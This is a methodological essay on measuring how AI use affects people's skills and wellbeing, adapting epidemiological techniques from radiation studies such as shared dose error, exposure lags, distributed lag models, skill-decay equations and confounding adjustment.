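Suppose researchers run the same classifier on everyone's chat logs, and it finds only half of the delegated hours. Every recorded dose is then half its true size, so a loss of half a point per hour looks like a loss of one point per hour. This is *shared error*, a mistake that affects many people's doses at once. Enrolling more people doesn't help, because the classifier will halve their doses too.

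Ordinary checks on a classifier can miss mistakes that mostly go in one direction, and those are the ones that shift everybody's estimated dose. *LLMs as Oracles* used a model to label 140,834 messages from 52 people according to whether the person was asking AI for a judgement or for help in reaching their own. Kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, was at least 0.67 between the model and each of two human experts, and about the same between the experts. But kappa doesn't show whether the model's mistakes mostly go in one direction.

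Radiation researchers deal with shared error by calculating many possible sets of doses. The Hanford nuclear site in Washington State released radioactive iodine in the late 1940s and early 1950s. About four decades later, researchers estimated how much had reached the thyroids of people living nearby. They did not know exactly how much iodine had escaped, how it had spread through the air or how much had got into milk, so they used a *Monte Carlo* method, which represents uncertainty by drawing plausible values at random.

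In each run, the program drew one value for the total release and applied it to the whole cohort. It drew other values that affected only some people, such as those who drank cow's milk. Each run produced a set of possible doses, one for every member of the study. The Hanford researchers used 100 of these sets, and a study of Ukrainian children and adolescents exposed to radiation from Chernobyl used 1,000.

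An AI study could do the same for its classifier. Here are three runs:

| Share of delegated hours the classifier finds | True dose of someone with 100 recorded hours | True dose of someone with 40 recorded hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 100 | 40 |
| 80% | 125 | 50 |
| 50% | 200 | 80 |

The two doses rise and fall together, so we can tell in the analysis that they share an error. A full version would also draw values for each department's unlogged use and each person's memory errors.

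Researchers then average each person's doses across the runs and fit the model to the averages. Stram and colleagues cite earlier work showing that fitting the model to each run separately and averaging the slopes biases the result towards zero.

Stram and colleagues prove that if the runs properly represent what is known about the true doses, researchers can ignore shared error when they test whether there is any effect. If AI does no damage, β is zero, and mistakes about the dose don't affect anyone's score. But if there is an effect, ignoring shared error makes the confidence interval too narrow and overstates the study's power.

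In the simplest case, an error multiplies everyone's dose by the same unknown factor, and their formula reduces to:

variance of the estimated slope = sampling variance + β²c²

where c is the standard deviation of that factor around an average of 1. A larger study has a smaller sampling variance, but β²c² stays the same. Suppose a study estimates a loss of 0.5 points per hour with a standard error of 0.05, and c is 0.2:

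| | 95% interval if researchers ignore shared error | 95% interval if they include it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original study | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.34 to 0.85 |
| Ten times as many people | 0.47 to 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.82 |

The upper limit moves most because the extra uncertainty grows with β. The larger study loses nearly all its benefit, so the money would be better spent on improving the classifier.

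Shared error matters much less when it is confined to small groups. Stram and colleagues examined the doses of 1,782 American veterans of nuclear weapons tests, who mostly shared errors only with people on the same ship or island. Even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, allowing for shared error barely changed the confidence intervals. They expect it to matter more at Mayak, a Soviet nuclear complex, where the estimates of workers' plutonium doses all depend on the same uncertain models of how the body absorbs the metal. In estimates of AI use, separate errors about many small departments resemble the veterans' case, while errors from a single classifier used for the whole cohort are closer to Mayak.

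### How accurately people report their AI use

No one appears to have published a reliability figure for the hours people report across all their AI tools. The closest evidence is a study by Emily McKinley and colleagues, which Dolan (2025) describes in *Most people rarely use AI*. They asked 455 members of the public how often they used AI, compared the answers with up to 90 days of browsing history, and found a moderate correlation.

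Under classical error, reliability is the square of the correlation between reported and true doses, so a correlation of 0.5 would mean a reliability of 0.25. But the browsing histories covered only Chrome and left out phone apps, so some of the mismatch probably came from gaps in the histories rather than from people's memories.

Self-reported use can look more accurate when averaged over a group. For a master's thesis, *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, Voncken (2025) compared survey answers from 24 people with the ChatGPT logs of a separate group of 24. Reported and logged use were similar in activity on a typical day and in session length. However, paragraph-length prompts were 54 percentage points more common in the survey answers than in the logs, which contained many more one-line prompts. A typical person's logs also covered four kinds of task, while a typical survey respondent reported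 two. Because the answers and logs came from different people, even the similar averages can't show that individuals reported their use accurately.

People seem especially poor at describing what they use AI for. *LLMs as Oracles* asked 52 participants to rank the ways they used AI, then checked the rankings against their chat histories. Only 12 correctly named their most frequent use. Asking AI to make a decision came first in the logs but third in the self-reports. Participants may have interpreted the categories differently from how the classifier applied them, but 92% agreed afterwards that its report described their use accurately. This is a problem for a study of lost skills, because measuring the dose would depend on telling requests for answers apart from requests for help.

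Occasional use is also easy to miss. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, asked workers on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research, whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study. About 11% said yes. But when the researchers examined the ChatGPT histories of 408 other workers who used it weekly, they found that 68% had done so.

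About 63% of the people surveyed also used ChatGPT weekly. If they behaved like the 408 workers who donated their histories, at least 43% of the whole survey sample should have said they had used AI on a study, even if nobody else ever had. This comparison is rough because the people who donated their histories may be unusual. Embarrassment doesn't obviously explain the gap, because a version of the survey that concealed individual answers gave a figure of 14%, which was not significantly higher than the original result. Forgetting is a plausible explanation, since AI assistance appeared in only 1% of the 408 workers' submissions.

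Until there is better evidence on how accurately people report their AI use, researchers can draw on studies of other media. Indeemo, a company that sells research software, has a blog post, *Why nobody can tell you how they use AI*, which cites a 2021 analysis by Parry and colleagues of 106 comparisons between reported and logged use of digital media. The two correlated only moderately. People may remember chatbot use better or worse than time on a phone or social media, so researchers should treat any reliability figure from those studies as provisional.

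### When distress changes what people remember

All these corrections assume that, among people with the same true dose, errors in the estimated dose are unrelated to the outcome. But people who feel distressed may dwell on their habits and overestimate their AI use. Suppose distressed people and everyone else both delegate an average of 10 hours of work a week to AI, but distressed people report 13 while everyone else accurately reports 10. AI use will appear to be linked to distress even if it has no effect.

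This is *outcome-dependent error*, which epidemiologists also call differential error. Regression substitution can enlarge the false association, and would double it with an assumed reliability of 0.5. The error also invalidates the test of no effect, and Stram and colleagues warn that the standard corrections tend to fail. The bias can also hide a real harm, for example if people who have become dependent on a chatbot understate their use.

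An experiment by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, hints at a related problem. They randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or for one day. Two weeks after the experiment, people who had taken the longer break reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time on AI than the others. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference in logged time was not statistically significant.

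People who had just gone two weeks without AI may have thought of themselves as lighter users than they were. But the logged estimate was too imprecise to rule out a real fall in use, and the logs covered only ChatGPT. The group with the longer break also reported less loneliness. If its members underestimated their use, an analysis of everyone's reported hours would exaggerate the link between AI use and loneliness.

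Researchers can reduce the risk that people's test results will affect how they report their AI use by recording that use every few weeks, before people take a skills test or know their scores. This helps less with distress, which may already be affecting people's memories when they answer. Usage logs are safer, provided that distressed people are no more likely than others to delete chats or refuse to share them.

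### A study to measure the errors

About 300 people could supply the missing reliability figure. They should come from the main cohort, because reliability depends on how much true use varies from person to person. The same errors lower reliability more in a group whose members use AI for similar amounts of time.

Participants would first answer the cohort's usual questions about the past year, then export their chat histories from every AI service they use. If they exported the histories first, they might look up the answers. About 100 of them would also run tracking software on their phones and computers for the next three months, to show how much use the exports miss. Two people would label by hand a random sample of sessions from each product and type of task, to find out whether the classifier misses more delegation than it wrongly reports.

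Researchers would then plot logged hours against reported hours and fit a straight line. They would use its slope in place of λ in regression substitution, and the line would also correct for any general tendency to overestimate. Random gaps in the logs would not bias the slope, but tracking software that missed 30% of everyone's use would make it 30% too low.

If the true slope is 0.5, a study of 300 people would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.44 to 0.56. Researchers would then multiply the uncorrected effect by between 1.8 and 2.3. With 100 people, the multiplier would be between 1.7 and 2.5.

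People who agree to share their logs may differ from those who refuse. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 237 of 1,131 users donated their chat histories, and donors were more likely to be single and had used the chatbot for longer. Since everyone in the cohort would already have answered the survey, researchers could compare the answers of people who shared their logs with those of people who refused, and give more weight to logs from the kinds of people who rarely share them.

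A developer could do part of this more easily. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI linked users' survey answers to their accounts. It could ask about hours of use in the same way, though the data would cover only its own products and the users who chose to answer.

The study should also check whether errors in estimated use depend on the outcome. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) linked a depression questionnaire to people's chat histories. Adding a question about remembered hours to such a study would show whether people with more symptoms misjudge their use differently from people with fewer.

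If half of the 300 participants had high distress scores, the study could detect a difference of about a third of a standard deviation in average reporting error between them and the rest. It could miss a smaller difference that would still distort the results of a large cohort. If distressed people overestimate their use more than others do, the main study should take its doses from logs, because applying the same correction to everyone's reported use would not remove the bias.

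## Modelling the delay between use and harm

Researchers can measure hours of AI use perfectly and still reach the wrong conclusion if they count the wrong hours. An hour from last week may be too recent to have done any harm, and an hour from five years ago may no longer matter. Radiation researchers account for this by weighting each dose by how long ago the person received it.

### Leaving out recent use

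The simplest method is a *lag*, a rule that ignores the most recent exposure. For someone who has used AI for 10 hours a week over the past three years, the cumulative dose depends on the lag:

| Lag | Hours counted |
| --- | --- |
| None | 10 × 52 × 3 = 1,560 |
| One year | 10 × 52 × 2 = 1,040 |
| Two years | 10 × 52 × 1 = 520 |

In their analysis of INWORKS, a study of nuclear workers, Daniels and colleagues used a lag of 10 years for solid cancers and 2 years for leukaemia. They chose both lags before looking at the results.

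Choosing the wrong lag can change the estimated effect without making the model fit the data any worse. Suppose, as an invented example, that only hours of use more than a year old do harm, and that every 100 of them lower a test score by half a point. The person in the table would then have lost 5.2 points. If everyone in the study has used AI for the same three years, each at a steady pace, an analysis with no lag will give a loss of 0.33 points per 100 hours. A one-year lag will give the correct 0.5, and a two-year lag will give 1.0. All three analyses fit the scores equally well, because each person's doses with no lag, a one-year lag and a two-year lag are in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1.

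When people started using AI at different times, a wrong lag can rank their doses in the wrong order. Suppose Ana has used AI for 5 hours a week for three years, and Ben for 20 hours a week for one year. Without a lag, Ben has the larger dose, 1,040 hours against 780. But harm takes a year to appear in this example, and only Ana has any hours more than a year old, so she has lost 2.6 points and he has lost none. An analysis without a lag would make heavy use look harmless. A three-year lag would also mislead, because it would give Ana a dose of zero and count her loss in the comparison group.

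*Lagging Exposure Information in Cumulative Exposure-Response Analyses* examines the bias that comes from assuming the wrong lag. Because the delay may also differ from person to person, it describes a way to estimate the size of the effect and the spread of delays together.

### Why searching for the best lag is risky

Researchers who don't know the right lag often try several and keep the one that fits best. *Mortality study of civilian employees exposed to contaminated drinking water*, about a US Marine base, used a 10-year lag because it usually had the best score on a standard measure of fit.

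Trying several lags carries the same risk as trying several skills tests. If AI did nothing and a researcher tried five unrelated lags, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, the risk of at least one would be:

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

The risk still grows, but more slowly than this, because real lags overlap. Gasparrini (2013) warns in *Modeling exposure–lag–response associations with distributed lag non-linear models* that confidence intervals calculated after choosing the best-fitting model are likely to be too narrow.

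Risk estimates can depend greatly on which lags and dose-response curves the analyst tries. In *Low dose radiation and cancer in A-bomb survivors*, Dropkin (2007) analysed survivors who had received no more than 20 millisieverts, trying lags from 5 to 44 years. With the usual 5-year lag and a straight-line relationship between dose and risk, none of the cancers showed a significant effect. With curved relationships and the best-fitting lags, the estimated risks were hundreds of times higher than the standard analysis implied. Those lags were 11.89 years for stomach cancer, 13.60 for lung cancer, 36.90 for liver cancer and 43.86 for all solid cancers together.

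The direction of the effect also changed with the lag. Low doses seemed to cause stomach cancer at lags of 5 to 21 years and to prevent it at lags of 29 to 41 years. They seemed to prevent liver cancer at lags of 10 to 23 years and to cause it at lags of 32 to 41 years. For lung cancer, the best-fitting lag was about 37 years, at which radiation appeared protective. Dropkin reported a lag of 13.60 years, which was the best fit among the lags at which radiation appeared harmful.

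After another researcher, Mark Little, criticised the significance tests, Dropkin (2009) replaced them with simulations in *Reanalysis of cancer mortality in Japanese A-bomb survivors*. These raised the threshold for preferring a curve to a straight line from 3.84 to between about 6 and 8, and most of the findings remained significant. But the simulations set the threshold for one lag at a time, so they did not account for the search across forty lags. The liver result was strong enough that it might also pass a stricter test. The lags were given to two decimal places but were far less certain than that. When Dropkin generated 200 artificial datasets from the fitted stomach cancer model, the best lag fell between 5 and 21 years in 196 of them.

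Researchers studying AI should choose their main lag before anyone sees the results, and report other lags only as a check. If they have no basis for choosing one, they can search across lags and account for that search in the significance test. They would shuffle the doses among similar people a thousand times, repeat the search after each shuffle, and count how often it produces a result at least as strong as the real one.

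### Dividing the past into windows

A lag treats all older exposure alike, whether it happened 11 years ago or 45. To find out whether the effect changes with time, Daniels and colleagues divided each worker's past into windows:

rate = baseline × (1 + β₁Z₁ + β₂Z₂ + ...)

For solid cancers, Z₁ is the dose the worker received 10 to 20 years ago, Z₂ the dose from 20 to 30 years ago, and so on. Each β is the excess relative rate per gray for its window. A dose moves from one window to the next as the years pass. If all the βs are equal, the formula is equivalent to an ordinary analysis with a 10-year lag.

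These are the estimates for solid cancers and for leukaemia (excluding one type that radiation does not seem to cause), with 90% confidence intervals:

| Years since exposure | Solid cancers, excess per gray | Leukaemia, excess per gray |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 10 | Not estimated | −0.55 (−6.57 to 5.46) |
| 10 to 20 | 0.69 (−0.06 to 1.43) | −0.84 (−6.25 to 4.58) |
| 20 to 30 | 0.69 (0.03 to 1.36) | 7.29 (1.00 to 13.6) |
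| 30 to 40 | 0.52 (−0.12 to 1.16) | 3.04 (−2.23 to 8.32) |
| 40 or more | 0.00 (−0.59 to 0.59) | 1.37 (−2.91 to 5.65) |

If a worker received 0.1 gray 25 years ago and another 0.1 gray 45 years ago, the estimates for separate time windows give a death rate from solid cancer of 1 + 0.69 × 0.1 + 0.00 × 0.1 times the baseline, or about 7% above it. The single estimate of 0.52 for all periods gives a rate about 10% above the baseline.

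The data don't establish that the risk of solid cancer fades after 40 years. If the risk per gray were the same in every window, chance would produce differences at least this large about 48% of the time (P = 0.479). A constant excess of 0.52 lies inside all four intervals.

The leukaemia figures are even less certain. They show no excess until 20 years after exposure, whereas an excess appeared within about two years among the atomic bomb survivors. Daniels and colleagues suggest that the delay may be longer in these workers. But the interval for the first window includes a substantial early excess, and the overall estimate of 2.68 per gray lies inside all five intervals.

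An earlier analysis of the INWORKS workers found that the risk of chronic myeloid leukaemia varied significantly with time since exposure (P = 0.021). After an update added about 2.5 million person-years, the variation was no longer significant (P = 0.409). The INWORKS data, now 10.72 million person-years, are enough to show that radiation raises the risk of cancer, but they give little information about how long after exposure the risk rises.

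Timing is hard to estimate partly because people with a high dose in one window often have a high dose in the next. If the doses in two windows have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of each estimated β is about five times what it would be if the doses were uncorrelated (1 ÷ (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 5.3). The study would need about five times as many people to reach the same precision.

The effects of recent and earlier AI use will be hard to separate, because someone who uses a chatbot every day this year probably used one last year. Timing is easiest to estimate from people whose use changed sharply, such as an employee who relied on AI throughout 2024 and then moved to a job that banned it. A study should seek out such people and use only two or three time windows, chosen in advance. If the outcome is a test score, the model would add up the points lost from use in each window instead of multiplying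 a rate.

### Letting the effect change smoothly

Windows assume that the effect jumps when a dose passes from one to the next. A *distributed lag model* replaces the jumps with a curve:

loss today = w(1)x(1) + w(2)x(2) + w(3)x(3) + ...

Here x(3) is the number of hours a person used AI three months ago, and w(3) is the number of points by which each of those hours lowers their score today. The simpler methods are special cases of this model. If w is the same for every month, the model is a cumulative total, and if w is zero for the first twelve months and constant afterwards, it is a cumulative total with a one-year lag.

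The formula still treats ten hours of use in a month as ten times as harmful as one hour. Gasparrini's *distributed lag non-linear models* drop this assumption by estimating the effect as a surface that can vary with both the size of a dose and the time since it.

Gasparrini tried the method on 3,347 uranium miners in the Colorado Plateau, 258 of whom had died of lung cancer. Their exposure to radon, a radioactive gas, was measured in working-level months. When the model wrongly assumed a straight-line relationship between dose and risk, the effect of timing was hidden, and the version with constant weights fitted best. When the model allowed a curve, the risk rose steeply up to about 50 working-level months a year and then levelled off. In this model, the effect of a year's exposure clearly varied with time, peaking 11 years later and disappearing after 30 to 35 years.

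Ignoring the timing of exposure would have given misleading predictions. A miner exposed to 20 working-level months a year had about twice the usual risk (a ratio of 2.05) if the exposure had happened 10 to 19 years earlier. If it had happened 30 to 39 years earlier, the risk was close to normal (1.04), though the interval ran from 0.64 to 1.70. A model that gave exposures the same weight whenever they happened estimated a ratio of 1.43 in both cases.

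A pattern over time was detectable among the miners with 258 deaths but not in INWORKS with 28,089, probably because radon had such a large effect on the miners. But Gasparrini chose the best of 36 models, so the estimates for the miners are less certain than their intervals suggest. The method also needs a detailed history of each person's exposure, which few studies of AI have. For now, most data on AI use can probably support only a couple of time windows.

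### Skills that fade and recover

All these models come from research on diseases, but practice may restore a lost skill. A cumulative dose never falls, so a model based on it implies that someone who stopped using AI two years ago is still as badly affected as on the day they stopped.

Two theoretical papers from late 2026 describe skill with an equation that allows for recovery. In Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, skill moves towards a maximum while a person works alone and towards a minimum while they rely on AI:

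rate of change of skill = k × (target − current skill)

The further a person's skill is from the target, the faster it changes. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, uses a similar equation but also considers different values of k for losing and relearning a skill. The constant k can be expressed as a half-life, the time it takes to close half the gap to the target. Frigerio and colleagues cite earlier research implying that cognitive skills people stop using have half-lives of weeks to months.

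Here is a run with invented numbers. An accountant scores 80 when in full practice and would eventually fall to 40 by relying entirely on AI. The half-life is six months for losing the skill and three months for relearning it. The accountant relies on AI for a year and then works without it for a year:

| Month | What the accountant has been doing | Unaided score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Working alone | 80 |
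| 6 | Relying on AI | 60 |
| 12 | Relying on AI | 50 |
| 15 | Working alone again | 65 |
| 18 | Working alone again | 72.5 |
| 24 | Working alone again | 78.1 |

Suppose a colleague reverses the accountant's order, working alone for the first year and relying on AI for the second. At month 24 they have the same cumulative dose, but the accountant scores 78.1 and the colleague 50. A one-year lag would be worse, because it would count all of the accountant's AI use and none of the colleague's. The person with the higher lagged dose would then have the higher score, and AI would appear to improve unaided skill.

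If skills fade in this way, the damage starts at once and recent use matters most, so researchers studying skill erosion should not copy the long lags of cancer research. A long lag makes more sense for a harm that depends on later events. For example, a trainee who never learnt the basics might do well for years and struggle only after promotion to a job that requires checking other people's work.

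The equation also predicts that the loss will level off. If the accountant alternated frequently between the two ways of working, spending half the time on each, the score would settle at about 67, however many hours of AI use accumulated.

To estimate the two half-lives, researchers would need to test people several times after they start relying on AI and several times after they stop. Lambiotte notes that studies of earlier technologies often measured slower learning or worse performance during use, and more rarely measured the loss of skills people already had.

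The equation may be too simple. It assumes that people relearn at the same rate however long they have been out of practice, but Frigerio and colleagues acknowledge that relearning may become harder after a long gap in some fields. They also point out that AI designed to teach could preserve a skill or even improve it. Nobody has yet fitted the equation to AI users' scores.

### When lost skill makes it costly to stop

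Both papers use the equation to model what happens when whole populations adopt AI. Their simulated workers choose between working alone, which pays according to their skill, and using AI, which pays the same whatever their skill. They occasionally compare themselves with another worker and are more likely to copy one who earns more. In Frigerio and colleagues' model, AI also pays less as more people use it, because its users' work becomes less original.

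The models can settle in either of two states, one with little AI use and high skill, the other with heavy AI use and low skill. Moving from the first to the second is easier than moving back. In the simplest version from Frigerio and colleagues, where an expert's work is worth 1, most workers switch to AI once its basic benefit reaches about 0.93, and they switch back only if that benefit falls to about 0.33. The gap between these thresholds narrows when the model tracks each person's skill separately, because people who still work alone stay more skilled than average.

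Lambiotte explains why going back is difficult by following one worker who gives up AI while everybody else keeps it. This worker has almost no skill left and earns little at first, so others have little reason to follow. The worker may also return to AI before the skill has recovered. Eroded skill therefore makes leaving AI harder the longer a person has used it. In the run above, the accountant would have restarted from 60 after six months of reliance, from 50 after a year, and from 42.5 after two years.

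With Lambiotte's standard settings, a population that relies on AI starts to return to independent work only if the payoff from using AI is less than 0.32 of what an expert gets working alone. Doubling the speed of relearning makes a return easier by raising this threshold to 0.49. The speed of skill erosion doesn't affect the threshold, but faster erosion makes it easier for a population to become dependent on AI. A temporary advantage for AI, such as a period of low prices, can also have a permanent effect. If workers reconsider their use of AI about once a week, a large enough advantage lasting roughly four months leaves the population relying on AI after the advantage ends.

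These results are theoretical and follow from the model's assumptions. Lambiotte did not calibrate the model against data, and the four months are only an illustration. In the model, workers are identical, never plan ahead and gain the same benefit from AI whether expert or beginner. In reality, experts may get more out of AI because they can spot its mistakes, which would change who adopts it and who gives it up.

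The models are still useful for designing studies, because they describe a feedback loop that would complicate any estimate of delay. People who lose a skill have more reason to keep using AI, so heavy use in the second year could result from skill lost in the first. Researchers need repeated measurements of both use and skill to see which changed first.

Frigerio and colleagues also derive a prediction that such measurements could test. They expect the gap in skill between current users and non-users, as a share of the largest possible gap, to be:

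ρ ÷ (1 + ρ), where ρ = 0.693 × persistence ÷ half-life

*Persistence* is roughly how long a person's present choice predicts their later ones. With a half-life of three months, the gap between current users and current non-users would be 19% of its maximum if persistence were one month, and 73% if it were twelve months. A survey comparing these groups could therefore find a small difference just because people switch often, even if constant reliance on AI would do great damage.

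### What the age of the technology allows

ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so by December 2026 nobody had used it for much more than four years. If such chatbots have an effect that takes ten years to appear, it could not show before about the end of 2032, and then only in people who started at the launch. For people who started in mid-2025, the earliest date would be mid-2035.

A lag excludes the most recent use, which shortens an already short history. A person who has used ChatGPT for 10 hours a week since its launch has a total dose of about 2,080 hours, or 1,040 with a two-year lag. With a five-year lag, everyone's dose is zero, so there is nothing to analyse. Older automation, such as the accounting system that staff relied on for more than a decade, has a longer history but replaced a narrower set of skills.

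The limit matters much less for harms that develop quickly. With a half-life of six months, as in the invented run, more than 99% of the eventual loss would occur within four years. For skills that fade this fast, the main obstacle is that there are too few unaided tests from before people started using AI.

### Age, calendar year and model generation

A longer history will not solve every problem of timing, because several measures of time move together. The year a person started using AI plus the number of years since then always equals the current year. A comparison that holds one of the three constant must therefore let the other two vary:

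| Comparison | What is the same | What differs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who started in 2023 and in 2025, both tested in 2026 | Calendar year | Years of use, and the models they started with |
| People who started in 2023, tested in 2024, and people who started in 2025, tested in 2026 | Years of use | Calendar year, and the models they started with |
| The same people, who started in 2023, tested in 2024 and in 2026 | The models they started with | Years of use, calendar year and age |

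If people who started in 2023 score lower in 2026 than those who started in 2025, the cause could be their two extra years of use, something about the early models, or the kind of person who adopted them. An 18-year-old in 2026 cannot have used ChatGPT before the age of 14, so researchers will also have to wait several years to study how adults fare after using it from early childhood.

INWORKS has the same difficulty. Daniels and colleagues examined time since exposure, age at exposure and current age separately because the three are closely related. The estimated excess for solid cancer was almost zero (0.01 per gray) for doses received before age 35, compared with 0.68 per gray for doses received between 35 and 50. It was also zero for doses received more than 40 years earlier. Both results may reflect the same pattern, since workers who survive 40 years after a dose were usually young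 when they received it.

The excess for solid cancer also varied with the date when workers were hired, for reasons that are still unknown. It was 0.20 per gray among workers hired before 1958 and 1.22 among those hired later. Early workers had been followed for longer, but the difference remained when Daniels and colleagues looked only at the period from 10 to 40 years after exposure. Errors in the recorded doses seem unlikely to explain all of it, because leukaemia showed no such difference and the doses came from the same records. Lung cancer accounts for much of the difference, so changes in smoking or in other exposures at work are possible causes.

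The generation of AI model that people first used could serve the same purpose as the date of hiring in studies of radiation workers. Researchers who found more harm among people who started in 2025 would have to ask whether the newer models were more harmful or the newer users differed from earlier ones.

Researchers can separate the effect of model generation from that of calendar time more easily than they can separate the effect of age, because people use different models at the same time. If they have recorded each person's hours of use for each model version, they can compare people who relied on different models but were the same age, had used AI for the same number of years and were tested in the same month.

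## Separating the effect of AI from its users' other differences

Two people can be the same age, rely on the same model and have used it for the same number of years, yet differ in other ways that affect their skills or mood. Researchers who study radiation workers have long worried about one such difference, smoking. If workers with high doses also smoke more, researchers will attribute to radiation some of the cancers that tobacco caused. Most studies of these workers have not adjusted properly for smoking.

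### How smoking can distort a radiation study

Doi and Yoshinaga (2025), in *Impact of confounding by smoking on cancer risk estimates in cohort studies*, simulated studies in which they knew the true effect of radiation. Each study followed 80,000 male radiation workers from age 20 to 80. A dose of 1 gray raised a man's death rate from cancer by 30%, and smoking raised it by 60%. Of the men with no radiation dose, 30% smoked, and this share changed with dose. Doi and Yoshinaga then estimated the effect of radiation without using the smoking data, and did this 1,000 times for each setting.

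With the strongest link tested between dose and smoking, the odds of smoking were 32 times as high at 1 gray as at zero, so about 93% of men with that dose smoked. This made the estimated effect of radiation about 110% too high. With a weak link, about 46% of men smoked at 1 gray, and the estimate was about 25% too high. When men with higher doses smoked less, the estimate was too low.

The strongest link is more plausible than it looks. Among Japanese radiation workers in their thirties, about 63% of those with doses below 10 millisieverts smoked, compared with 78% of those with doses above 100. Extending that trend to 1 gray gives a figure close to 32, although the result depends heavily on the average dose in the higher-dose group, which Doi and Yoshinaga had to assume. J-EPISODE, a study of Japanese radiation workers, did collect data on smoking. Adjusting for smoking cut the excess relative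 risk (ERR) for all cancers except leukaemia from 0.80 to 0.29 per sievert, but the intervals around both estimates include zero.

A larger cohort did not help. These are the results with the strongest link:

| Men in each simulated study | Average overestimate | Share of 95% intervals that contained the true effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 | 103% | 67% |
| 80,000 | 107% | 19% |
| 200,000 | 108% | 0.6% |

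The extra people made the intervals narrower, but they were centred on the wrong value. A huge study of AI users that ignored an important difference between them could likewise give a very precise wrong answer.

Estimates of small effects are the easiest to distort. When 1 gray raised the death rate by only 10%, ignoring smoking produced an estimate of this effect more than four times the true value. If AI causes only a modest loss of skill, a modest difference between its users and other people could produce a false effect of the same size.

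### How much a hidden trait could explain

Researchers can calculate the size of such a false effect by hand. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI does not make anyone dependent, but being lonely doubles a person's risk of dependence. If 40% of heavy users are lonely and 20% of other people are, and the risk for someone who isn't lonely counts as 1, the average risks are:

heavy users: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4

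other people: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2

Dividing one by the other gives 1.17, so heavy users will become dependent about 17% more often even though AI has done nothing. In general:

false relative risk = [1 + p₁(R − 1)] ÷ [1 + p₀(R − 1)]

Here R is the factor by which the trait multiplies the risk, p₁ is the share of heavy users who have the trait, and p₀ is the share of other people who do. The formula comes close to Doi and Yoshinaga's simulations. If smoking multiplies the risk by 1.6, and 93% of men exposed to 1 gray smoke compared with 30% of unexposed men, the formula gives a false increase of 32%. The true increase was 30%, so the estimate roughly doubled.

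*Lung Cancer in Railroad Workers Exposed to Diesel Exhaust* uses this kind of calculation. The researchers had no smoking histories for the cohort, so they took smoking habits for each type of job from their earlier study and from a survey of 514 workers. They calculated that smoking would generally have raised the relative risk of lung cancer by a factor of 1.1 to 1.2, and divided their results by these factors.

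The formula also limits the false relative risk that a single hidden trait can produce, which can't exceed either R or p₁ ÷ p₀. A trait that is twice as common among heavy users can therefore at most double their apparent risk. In the example, even if loneliness multiplied the risk of dependence by ten, the false relative risk would be only 1.64. If a study found three times as much dependence among heavy users, the result would be hard to explain by one trait, though several traits together could have a larger effect.

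For test scores, the calculation is simpler. If overwork lowers a person's score by 5 points, and 40% of heavy users are overworked compared with 20% of light users, the false difference is:

(0.40 − 0.20) × 5 = 1 point

Researchers could ignore this if heavy users had lost 6 points more than light users, but not if the difference were only 1 point.

### Comparing like with like

When researchers have recorded a trait, they can remove its influence by comparing heavy and light users only within groups that share it, which epidemiologists call *stratification*. Suppose staff in busy departments lose 8 points in two years because they have no time to practise, staff in quiet departments lose 3, and AI makes no difference in either. If 80 of 100 heavy users work in busy departments but only 20 of 100 light users do, heavy users will lose an average of 7 points and light users 4. This 3-point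 gap disappears when researchers compare users within each type of department, because heavy and light users there lose the same number of points.

The INWORKS study of nuclear workers stratifies much more finely. Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues (2023), in *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers*, used this model:

death rate = exp(αₖ) × (1 + βZ)

Each k is a group of workers who match on country, sex, age, decade of birth, type of job, length of employment and monitoring for neutrons. The term exp(αₖ) is the death rate in that group without radiation, Z is the dose and β is the excess relative rate per gray. Every group has its own baseline, but they all share the same β. The analysis therefore compares workers who are alike on these measures but received different doses.

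The choice of groups made little difference to the estimate in INWORKS. Grouping workers only by country, age, sex and birth cohort gave an excess relative rate of 0.49 per gray for solid cancers, compared with 0.52 in the full model. A study of AI could group people by job, department, age and their score before they had access to the tool.

Researchers should avoid matching on anything that AI use itself changes. If using AI makes people less confident, and less confident people practise less, then comparing only people with equal confidence will hide part of the harm. *COSMOS-E*, a guide to reviewing observational studies, warns about this kind of matching. It adds that more elaborate adjustments, such as regression and propensity scores, still assume that researchers have measured every important trait.

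### Outcomes that AI cannot affect

Richardson and colleagues had no data on individual workers' smoking, so they tested indirectly whether it explained the link between radiation and cancer. They first excluded lung cancer, which is strongly tied to smoking. If smoking had explained most of the link, the estimate should have fallen sharply, but it fell only from 0.52 to 0.46 per gray. Because smoking also causes other cancers, they then excluded a much longer list of smoking-related types. The estimate was again 0.52, although with only 8,889 deaths left, the 90% confidence interval ran from 0.10 to 0.99.

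They also looked at chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease strongly linked to smoking but not known to be linked to low doses of radiation. If workers with high doses had smoked more, deaths from COPD should have risen with dose too. The estimate was 0.12 per gray, with an interval from −0.43 to 0.68. This is mildly reassuring, but the interval also includes a link as strong as the one for cancer. Among British workers, Haylock and colleagues found some evidence that COPD became less common as dose rose, which would suggest that smoking was hiding some of radiation's effect. But other diseases linked to smoking became more common with dose, so even the direction of the bias is unclear.

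COPD is a *negative control outcome* here, one that the exposure should not affect. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for a good one: the exposure must not cause it, directly or indirectly, and it must be open to the same biases as the outcome under study. An outcome unrelated to smoking would meet the first condition but could not reveal whether smoking had distorted the results.

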